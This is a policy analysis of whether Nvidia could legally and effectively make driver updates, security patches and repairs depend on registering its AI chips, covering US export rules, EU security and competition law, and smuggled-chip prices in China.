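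According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials then went further in meetings with industry groups, saying that updating software on a computer with such a chip would count as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip's use. He finds the legal basis unclear, since a company that updates a program is arguably not doing anything to the chip itself. He wants BIS to explain its reasoning in an official document.

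His objection seems weaker for a driver than for most software. A database program may happen to run on a machine with an Ascend chip, but a driver's only purpose is to operate the chip. If BIS's reading is right at all, an Nvidia engineer who emails a driver to the owner of a known smuggled H100 is servicing that H100.

BIS has been inconsistent about how far the guidance reaches. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reports that the BIS press release at first described using the Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a violation, and that BIS later removed those words. China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless threatened legal consequences for companies that followed the guidance. The threat concerned Huawei's chips, but it shows the trouble a company with business in both countries could face if it refused service on Washington's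 instructions.

### Does the prohibition reach a public download?

Probably not, in the ordinary case. BIS presumes that every Ascend 910C is tainted, but most H100s left Nvidia's supply chain lawfully. When the customer in Shenzhen downloads a driver from Nvidia's public page, Nvidia does not learn which chip the file is for. It knows that smugglers have got hold of some of its chips, but the prohibition depends on what a company knows about a particular item. (The customer himself breaks the rule if he knows the chip's history, because it also covers using the chip. US authorities would have difficulty doing anything about it.)

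A company can't rely on ignorance indefinitely, because US regulators may infer that it knew the facts if it deliberately avoided them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, BIS warned companies that deal in advanced chips against such "self-blinding" in a policy statement issued alongside the Ascend guidance.

This gives a vendor considering a register a reason to ask customers for little information. If Nvidia required attestation before each download, it would see chip B's identity and an IP address in Shenzhen, and might then have to refuse the file. Asking for more information would mean turning away more customers.

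BIS could also supply the knowledge itself by publishing the serial numbers of smuggled chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS listed hundreds of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in violation of US rules, and announced that servicing them in any way required its permission. A list of chips would similarly restrict support desks, repairers and Nvidia's attestation service. It would do little about a download page that doesn't require a serial number, unless BIS also told Nvidia to require one.

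Prosecutors have so far concentrated on people who move chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes three smuggling cases from 2025. In the largest, smugglers relabelled at least $160 million worth of chips and declared them as goods such as "adapters". All three cases concern buying and shipping chips rather than providing drivers or repairs, so none of them tested BIS's warning about updates in court.

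The US government could use its existing rules to tie chip support to registration. Under a January 2026 policy, BIS attaches conditions to licences for exporting some older chips to China, including checks on customers and limits on who may use the chips remotely. It could add a condition that the buyer keep each chip registered. Breaching that condition would violate General Prohibition 9, and once Nvidia knew of the breach, General Prohibition 10 would bar it from servicing the chip. This would work only for chips exported under such a licence, not for the many that needed no licence when they were sold.

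### Free security updates in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network, which seems to include AI accelerators and their drivers. The Act, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities and distribute security updates "without delay" and for free. They must do this for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Each update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

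Under a narrow exception, a manufacturer and a business customer may agree on different terms for a "tailor-made" product, one fitted to a particular purpose for that customer. A standard H100 sold to a bank doesn't qualify, but a machine that Nvidia designed for one national laboratory might, provided that both sides explicitly agreed to the different terms.

The duty to supply updates begins on 11 December 2027. It covers products first supplied to the EU market from that day, and older products if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A B200 that a German company bought in 2026 falls outside it, even if the chip is still running in 2030. A unit first sold in Germany in 2028 is covered, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, confirms that this applies even if the design is older. For software, the guidance treats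 a later version as a new product only if it is a substantial modification, so some driver updates may stay outside the Act for a while.

One duty already applies to both old and new products. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and tell affected users how to protect themselves. Nvidia would be in a strange position if it told the owner of an unregistered chip about a flaw but refused to send the patch.

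The Act does not expressly forbid a vendor to ask for registration before supplying a patch. Nvidia could argue that a free account is not a charge, and a quick login would probably be acceptable. Refusing a patch because a lawful owner had not recorded the chip's location would be much harder to defend, since the Act makes no exception for unregistered users. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Nvidia, 2.5% of revenue in its last full year is about $5.4 billion.

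The customer in Shenzhen gains no enforceable right under these rules if his chip never entered the EU market. But once Nvidia has to give a driver freely to owners in Germany, it has little chance of keeping the same file from him.

### Is an eight-GPU machine a server?

An older EU rule, Regulation 2019/424, covers server firmware. According to the European Commission, manufacturers must provide firmware security updates free of charge, and the latest firmware version either free or at a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory cost". Both duties continue for at least eight years after the manufacturer puts the last unit of a model on the market.

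*Servers and data storage products*, a guide from Slovenia's chamber of commerce (GZS), defines a server as a computer that provides services to other devices over a network, so an accelerator sold on its own is not a server. But an H100 usually reaches its owner inside a server, and the regulation's definition of firmware covers the code in a machine's components. The regulation also exempts servers with built-in accelerators from its limits on idle power, an exemption they would not need if the regulation did not cover them.

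Some AI machines may be exempt. GZS lists exemptions for "large servers" and for servers with more than four processor sockets. A typical eight-GPU machine has two central processors, so it exceeds four only if its GPUs count too. The regulation treats accelerators as a separate category, which suggests they don't count. An NVL72, which fills a rack, might be exempt as a large server.

Where the regulation applies, it binds the server's manufacturer, which is Nvidia for a DGX and Dell or Supermicro for most other machines. Dell could not lawfully refuse firmware security updates to an unregistered owner in France just because Nvidia had asked it to.

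The Commission is revising these rules. A working draft from 2025 would ban parts pairing, according to Compliance & Risks, a company that tracks product regulation. Parts pairing means using software to make a machine reject replacement parts that its maker has not approved. If the ban stays in the final rules, it could conflict with a firmware lock that prevents a second-hand GPU board from starting until somebody registers it.

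### Tying and aftermarkets

Competition law restricts what a powerful company can demand in return for something its customers need. The leading American case on repairs is *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). In the mid-1980s, Kodak stopped selling parts for its photocopiers to owners who used independent repair companies. The repair companies sued, and Kodak argued that it faced so much competition in copiers that exploiting owners over repairs would lose it sales of new machines.

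The Supreme Court refused to throw the case out on that ground. Buyers often cannot estimate a machine's lifetime repair costs when choosing it, and once they own it, switching to another brand is expensive. A company might therefore profit from overcharging its existing customers. A jury later found against Kodak.

A tying claim normally requires that the seller refuse to supply one product unless the customer also takes another, and a register entry is not a product. This weakens a claim against Nvidia, even though owners of its chips are locked in at least as firmly as owners of Kodak copiers were, and Nvidia has more power over new sales than Kodak did. A claim would be stronger if Nvidia sold replacement boards only to customers who bought its support contract, because independent repairers would lose business, much as they did with Kodak.

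Fleet Intelligence is a product, so companies that sell rival monitoring tools might object to Nvidia requiring it. They would have to show real harm to competition, which could be difficult while Fleet Intelligence is free and customers can run other tools alongside it.

Many American courts have read the Kodak decision narrowly, applying it mainly where a company changed its policy after customers had bought its products. Nvidia would therefore face less legal risk if it announced a registration condition before selling its next generation of chips than if it imposed one on H100s that people bought in 2023.

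EU law is a closer fit because one of the abuses it lists for dominant companies is making a contract depend on extra obligations unrelated to its subject. Nvidia would reply that preventing smuggling is a legitimate reason to ask where a chip is. That defence is reasonable if customers only have to fill in a short form, but weaker if Nvidia also used the data to see which of them were buying from AMD.

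Competition authorities have already scrutinised Nvidia. China approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included a ban on tying products together or imposing unreasonable terms. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. French officials searched Nvidia's offices in 2023, and news outlets reported in 2024 that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the company penalised customers who bought from rivals. These inquiries are about sales rather than registration. The Chinese one is the most relevant, because a regulator that already objects to Nvidia's terms could treat a demand to register lawfully sold chips as another unreasonable term.

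### A vendor's choice or a government's order

Some of these rules would matter much less if the US government ordered the tie and Nvidia merely carried it out.

| Rule | If Nvidia chooses the tie | If the US government orders it |
|---|---|---|
| General Prohibition 10 | Requires refusal for chips Nvidia knows are smuggled, and is silent on lawful unregistered ones | The same, but BIS could extend it through licence conditions |
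| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies to chips sold in the EU | Still applies |
| Regulation 2019/424 | Applies, mostly to server makers | Still applies |
| US competition law | Applies, though the case looks weak | Would probably give way to a clear federal order |
| EU competition law | Applies | Nvidia could plead the order, with uncertain success |

A US order is not a defence to breaching an EU regulation, so a company facing conflicting obligations would have to ask one government for an exemption. The conflict over patches may be small, because General Prohibition 10 mostly concerns smuggled chips outside Europe, while the Cyber Resilience Act concerns chips sold inside it. They would conflict if, for example, someone diverted a chip to Germany in breach of a US licence and sold it to an unsuspecting university.

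A single EU country could not easily order such a tie either, because national law cannot override a duty in an EU regulation. The Act does let countries add security requirements when chips are bought or used for specific purposes such as defence. The EU could change its own rules.

### Tenants on unpatched machines

A neocloud may run several customers' programs on one server. If the driver has a security flaw, one tenant can attack the others, and only the neocloud can install the patch. In July 2025, for example, the security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that gives isolated programs access to a machine's GPUs. A malicious tenant could use a three-line file to break out of isolation and take control of the server, along with any models and data that others kept there.

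A neocloud deciding whether to register may ignore its tenants' losses or count only part of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unpatched neocloud has a one-in-20 chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $500,000 and its tenants $4 million. Its own expected loss is $25,000 a year, so if registering costs $50,000, it will go without patches. Its tenants then face an expected loss of $200,000 a year, which most of them know nothing about. The penalty for not registering therefore falls mostly on tenants, who didn't make the decision.

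Releasing a patch to only some owners also leaves anyone still running the old driver more exposed than before. Attackers can compare the two versions to see what changed, which often leads them to the flaw.

BIS took a similar risk with its aircraft list. It wanted to ground the planes, and said that denying them service abroad effectively stopped their international flights. Yet many kept flying inside Russia, carrying passengers who had not broken any export rules.

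### What Microsoft did about unlicensed Windows

Microsoft faced much the same choice with pirated copies of Windows. In 2005 it began requiring users to prove their copy was genuine before they could download most extras from its website. It kept sending security updates to unlicensed copies through Windows' automatic update system, partly because infected computers can attack those of paying customers. It had been stricter with service packs (large bundles of fixes and new features), blocking them on copies with certain widely pirated keys.

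Security updates proved hard to separate from extras. In 2006, Microsoft released Internet Explorer 7 only for genuine copies of Windows. A year later, it made the browser available to everyone because the new version was safer than the old one.

Even when patches were offered to everyone, some people did not install them. In October 2008 Microsoft fixed a flaw that the Conficker worm began to exploit the next month, but the worm still infected millions of computers. Some security researchers suspected that owners of pirated copies had switched off automatic updates to avoid Microsoft's piracy checks. Their suspicion was reasonable because in 2006 Microsoft had used the update system to deliver a program that checked whether Windows was genuine and reported back to the company. If Nvidia put a registration check in the same file as a security fix, the owner of chip B would have a good reason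 to refuse both.

Microsoft has since tied some patches to enrolment. When ordinary support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, it offered consumers another year of security updates if they signed up with a Microsoft account. In most countries they also had to pay $30, back up their settings or spend reward points. In Europe, Microsoft dropped those conditions after consumer groups objected, but still required the account. In practice, then, a vendor can require a login, at least for an old product whose normal support has ended. Microsoft did not ask those users to prove where their computers were.

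### Can Nvidia separate patches from other updates?

The obvious compromise is to give security patches to everyone and reserve performance updates and support for registered accelerators. EU law partly supports this, since the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible.

Nvidia already puts security fixes into older driver branches for one to three years while adding new functions to later ones. It could leave the older branches open to all and require registration for the newest. But the Act generally requires five years of security fixes, so Nvidia would have to maintain old branches for longer in Europe.

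The Act offers an easier option that would undermine the compromise. A manufacturer may stop patching an old version if users can move to the latest one free and without additional costs. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, reports that the Commission counts having to buy new hardware as such a cost, but not the ordinary trouble of updating. Nvidia could therefore save itself years of work on old branches by giving every European owner the newest driver, performance improvements included, but then it couldn't reserve that driver for registered chips.

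Some fixes cannot be separated cleanly from other changes. Fixing how a driver manages memory may change its speed. The kernel driver, user-space driver and firmware also have to match, so a patch to one can require new versions of the others.

General Prohibition 10 makes no exception for security. Nvidia could post a patch publicly, but on BIS's reading it could not send the same patch to a customer it knew had a smuggled chip. BIS could remove the doubt about public patches by stating that releasing a security patch to everyone does not count as servicing any particular chip. The US government would lose very little by doing so, because the owner of a smuggled chip can usually find a copy of a patch within days.

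Those few days are the best argument for the compromise. A short delay in performance updates costs the owner at most a few hundred dollars per chip, but the days just after a security patch comes out can be the most dangerous. By withholding that patch, Nvidia would barely penalize the owner and would leave his tenants with much of the risk.

Most of the recent gains in speed came from open-source programs, so the compromise would leave Nvidia little to reserve for registered accelerators beyond engineers' help, replacement boards and, briefly, the first drivers for a new generation of chips.

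## Which buyers would register a chip to keep these services?

Most lawful owners would probably register if monitoring put little burden on them, but they seem to care more about buying their next chips than about support for the ones they have. Buyers of smuggled chips can't register honestly, and they already pay well above the American price for servers that Nvidia refuses to support.

### A test for owners

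An owner who is allowed to register a chip has good reason to do so if *V* × (1 − *r*) is greater than *M*. *V* is the value of the vendor's services over the chip's life, ignoring substitutes, *r* is the share of that value she could get elsewhere, and *M* is what she would lose by being monitored.

If we assume that *V* is 40% of the chip's price and *r* is 0.8, the remaining value is 0.4 × (1 − 0.8), or 8% of the price. That is $3,200 on a $40,000 chip.

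The 40% is meant for a new chip. Its owner could lose a third of the chip's possible output by missing a year of software gains, and would also lose repairs and engineers' help. For an older chip that gains little from updates, 10% might be more accurate. *r* combines very different services. An owner can copy nearly all the software, but may find nobody outside Nvidia who understands the backplane of a 72-chip rack. The table shows how much of the chip's price is at stake for other values of *r*.

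| Share obtainable elsewhere | New chip (*V* = 40%) | Older chip (*V* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
| None | 40% | 10% |

For the buyer of a smuggled chip, losing the services is like paying the smuggler 8% more.

### What does being monitored cost?

Registering a chip would cost its owner very little money. Fleet Intelligence is free to owners, and location checks look cheap even for whoever runs them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost under $1 million. The checks would also need 100 to 500 servers at known places, at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25 to $125 for each of the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence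 already covers.

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "burdensome", and asked for a study of whether they would work.

Distrust may be a bigger obstacle for owners than the price of the equipment. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips, and Transformer suggests that the American tracking bill had fuelled their concern. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and timing a signal to a chip doesn't require one. But that might not reassure a Chinese company that bought its chips lawfully and then had to explain to Beijing why they were reporting to an American server.

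Chinese companies that fear US sanctions would also be very unlikely to register as owners of Nvidia chips. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, says that many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books because of this fear.

A company that is allowed to use its chips today may still worry that the rules will change. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance on chips sold to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) reports that such sales need a licence, but that companies could keep operating chips they had already bought without a licence until further notice. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours stricter controls, wants the department to start taking that access away. A subsidiary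 in Singapore might well stay out of the register, however good the support, because registering its chips now would help identify them for such a crackdown.

### Four owners

A large American cloud company would find registration easy, because it knows where its chips are and presumably has support contracts already. It also needs Nvidia's help less than most owners do, because it can employ its own specialists and keep plenty of spares. But even if it could replace 95% of the services, the rest would be worth $800 per chip, or $80 million on 100,000 chips. It would readily hand over serial numbers and addresses but might argue about other requirements. Its main objection would probably be commercial, since monitoring could show Nvidia how busy the chips were, and the biggest cloud companies design rival chips.

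For a neocloud in Malaysia, the answer depends on its customers. Suppose it has 1,000 B300s (Blackwell Ultra chips) at $40,000 each, so that the reserved services are worth $3.2 million to it. If none of its customers minds, *M* is a little staff time and it registers. But suppose a Chinese company rents 100 of the chips and would leave rather than use monitored ones. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites an American rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300. At that rate the customer pays $6.3 million a year, nearly twice what the services are worth over the chips' whole life. Unless the neocloud could quickly find another tenant, it would rather do without support. (Fleet Intelligence doesn't record who has rented a chip, but a nervous customer might not believe that.)

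A Chinese laboratory with smuggled B300s cannot choose to register them. It bears the 8% and tries to reduce it by finding a good repair shop or hiring an engineer who has run a similar cluster.

Some owners have chips that are too old to attest, such as a university with A100s, which Fleet Intelligence doesn't cover. If Nvidia reserved its services for chips that could prove their identity through Fleet Intelligence, the university would lose them even if it were willing to register. If Nvidia accepted a serial number instead, the university would gain 2% of the chip's price according to the table, or $200 on a chip worth $10,000. That would justify filling in a form, but perhaps not connecting an isolated cluster to the internet.

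The gap that old chips leave in a register matters because they are still sold as substitutes for newer ones. A Shenzhen reseller that had run out of B300 servers was offering H200s, H100s and A100s as the best alternatives, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Freedom Bunker. None of those three chips can attest through Fleet Intelligence.

### What do buyers in China pay without support?

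Nvidia has said since at least July 2025 that it does not support diverted chips. In April 2026 it told Reuters that, for large, complex systems, "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure". Prices since then suggest that many buyers disagree.

Reporters have repeatedly asked traders what an eight-chip server costs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* repeat figures from the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* takes its figures from a Washington Post reporter who shopped in Shenzhen's electronics market.

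| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | Ratio | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 (implied) | 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over $1.1 million | About $400,000 | 2.8 | Thubron |
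| November 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–7 | Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | About $3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–4 | Freedom Bunker |

These are mostly asking prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* says that the New York Post could not verify the listings, and that people in the trade thought many sellers were middlemen or scammers. The reports also give widely different American prices, which explains most of the difference between the last two rows. But the reports consistently show that a B300 server cost several times as much in China in December 2026 as a year earlier.

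The 8% loss is $44,000 per server at the American price of $550,000, and about $240,000 at the Chinese price. The first figure is probably too low, because missing updates reduce the output of a machine that the buyer values at $3 million or more. According to Freedom Bunker, the Chinese price had risen from 15 million yuan to 22 million in a few months, an increase of about $1 million. Even a buyer who had no substitutes and lost the full 40%, or $1.2 million, would lose only slightly more than that increase.

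As prices rose, some companies could no longer afford to buy a server and were looking at renting one instead, for as much as 190,000 yuan ($27,000) a month, according to Reuters' sources. The price therefore shows only what the keenest buyers will pay.

Because so few servers are available, a loss of support may not reduce the number that arrive. If it lowers buyers' bids by 8%, from $3 million to $2.76 million, a smuggler who bought the server for $550,000 still has over $2.2 million for transport, bribes and profit, which is a strong incentive to continue. Tying support to registration would then reduce the smuggler's profit but stop very few chips.

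Stricter enforcement against the hardware itself raised the price far more. Traders told Reuters that the spring shortage followed the March prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder. The autumn increase came as the United States restricted remote access and Nvidia halted server shipments to Southeast Asia.

All these buyers paid a great deal for chips with no warranty and no help from Nvidia's engineers, but they could still download Nvidia's drivers and CUDA. Their purchases therefore don't show what they would pay for a chip that stopped working without a fresh licence.

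### How much hardware gets through?

Estimates of diversion run to billions of dollars, though courts have tested only part of the evidence. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty in the $160 million relabelling case in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export the H100 and H200 chips over about seven months.

The Financial Times estimated a much larger trade, with at least $1 billion worth of banned chips reaching China in three months of 2025. It based the estimate on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. One company, Gate of the Era, had reportedly sold several hundred B200 racks for almost $400 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

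The largest criminal case, which remains unproven, concerns $2.5 billion of servers that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to smuggle the servers' GPUs to China (Gerut, Fortune, 2026). He pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Equipment worth $510 million allegedly reached China within a few weeks. At $500,000 a server, that would be about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips.

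China's armed forces are a clear example of a buyer that would not register chips for any offer of support. A unit that develops nuclear weapons would not install an American monitoring agent to get faster technical help. FDD cites a June 2026 New York Times report that the People's Liberation Army sought advanced Nvidia chips both before and after the US controls, reportedly for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. FDD adds that, according to the procurement documents, the army continued to buy Nvidia chips even as it used more of Huawei's. Such documents are better evidence that the army wanted the chips than that it received them.

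Some buyers go to China because they cannot buy openly at home. A Shenzhen seller told the Washington Post that his customers included Russians and Iranians. If that is true, they pay the Chinese markup for hardware with no official support in China or at home.

### The next shipment or the last one?

The best evidence that registration can appeal to lawful buyers concerns new chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that he would promise to use Fleet Intelligence. He was talking about approval to buy chips, not access to drivers or repairs.

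Rudometkin also complained that honest customers in Malaysia, who had already passed background checks, now faced another layer of compliance. He was willing to accept that burden to get new chips. But he is only one seller, and he was speaking on the day Nvidia announced the requirement. Promising to install a tool is also easier than persuading every customer to keep it running.

Nvidia and its resellers have been using supply to make much larger demands. Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies signing new contracts, by word of mouth, to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). After the new remote-access rule, chip sellers told neoclouds to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying, according to Singh (*Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*).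 Faisal (2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*) relays a report that Nvidia also wants to know who a neocloud's customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips.

A neocloud would lose far more by giving up a large customer than by installing a free monitoring program. Nvidia and the resellers evidently believe neoclouds value access to chips enough to consider giving up such a customer. But these reports describe what sellers demanded and don't include how many neoclouds agreed.

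The condition that Nvidia attached to partner status in Southeast Asia also relies partly on supply as an incentive. According to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian account of the Bloomberg report, partners get preferential access to Nvidia's most sought-after accelerators. A company that enrols its chips to become a partner may therefore be doing so to get that access.

Support for the Malaysian neocloud's 1,000 chips is worth $3.2 million under the assumptions above, less than the $6.3 million it might lose by upsetting its Chinese customer. Suppose it wants 1,000 more chips and expects to make a profit of $10,000 on each over the chip's life, an invented but modest figure. The next shipment would then be worth $10 million to it, which is more than the possible loss.

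Losing supply can also frighten a neocloud's lenders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* describes Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a deal to provide computing to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. After the shipments stopped, bankers reportedly held back about $500 million in credit. A lapsed support contract seems unlikely to have that effect. Some neoclouds depend on Nvidia for money as well as chips. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the company as backstopping its customers.

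This makes supply a strong reason for an expanding company to register, but it does little to deter one that intends to cheat once and disappear. At the rental price that Freedom Bunker cites, an eight-chip B300 server running around the clock earns about $500,000 a year. Selling it at the Shenzhen price would bring in as much as six years of rent, before the middlemen's cut. A shell company that plans to close after one large sale doesn't care whether Nvidia will supply it next year, let alone whether it gets support.

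Nvidia's control of supply also gives it less influence over buyers who can get chips elsewhere. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers have been offering thousands of second-hand or uninstalled B300s since the remote-access rule. Jack Duhamel, president of the online marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule. A company that Nvidia has turned away could buy some of these chips without joining Fleet Intelligence.

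Support might matter most to second-hand buyers, who don't inherit the first owner's support contract. They already have their chips, so a place in Nvidia's queue matters less to them. If Nvidia offered support to those who registered, it would also learn where some used chips had gone, at a time when smugglers have an unusually good reason to buy them.
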